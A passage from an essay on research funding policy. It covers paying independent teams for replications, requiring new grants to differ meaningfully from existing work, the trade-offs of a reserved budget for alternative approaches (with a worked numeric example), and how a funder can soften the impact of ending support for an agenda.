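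A funder that pays for a replication should choose a team that doesn't depend on the agenda's success, and should publish the result whatever it is. Few researchers build a career on repeating other people's work, so the funder may have to pay more than it would for a new project of the same size. The original researchers should comment on the design before the work starts, because they will find it harder to dismiss a test they have accepted.

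To require a real difference, the funder could ask each applicant what might make the existing teams fail but not this one. In the earlier ten-team example, a seventh team added far more by using a method that avoided a shared obstacle than by using the usual method. A new name or a slightly different training formula rarely avoids such an obstacle. The rule should exempt replications, because nobody will repeat earlier work if every grant has to be different.

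Reserving money for alternatives protects them from reviewers' bias against novelty, but it can also protect bad proposals from fair criticism. Suppose a funder sets aside $3 million. On the crowded agenda, each million would return 2 units, or 6 in all. Among the alternatives, the best million would return 4 units, and each of the other two would return 1. If the funder spends the whole reserve on alternatives, it also gets 6 units, because the weak projects cancel out the gain from the good one. If it spends one million on the best alternative and moves the rest back to the crowded agenda, it gets 8.

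A reserve therefore needs a minimum standard for projects, and the funder should be free to leave some of the money unspent. An unusual project that is very likely to fail can still meet the standard if its success would be valuable enough. But it should have a clear hypothesis, a team that can do the work, and a possible result that would count against the hypothesis. The funder could start with small grants and expand those that produce evidence, much as Booth recommended for new drug targets.

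Stopping is the hardest response to reverse, because researchers find other jobs and stop maintaining their tools. In the worked example, a funder that stops after a negative test abandons a valid agenda one time in five. If it provides most of the money, its exit may end the agenda, and other funders may treat the decision as new evidence. It can reduce these risks by publishing the test results behind its decision, paying someone to keep the tools and data available, and stating what result would persuade it to return.
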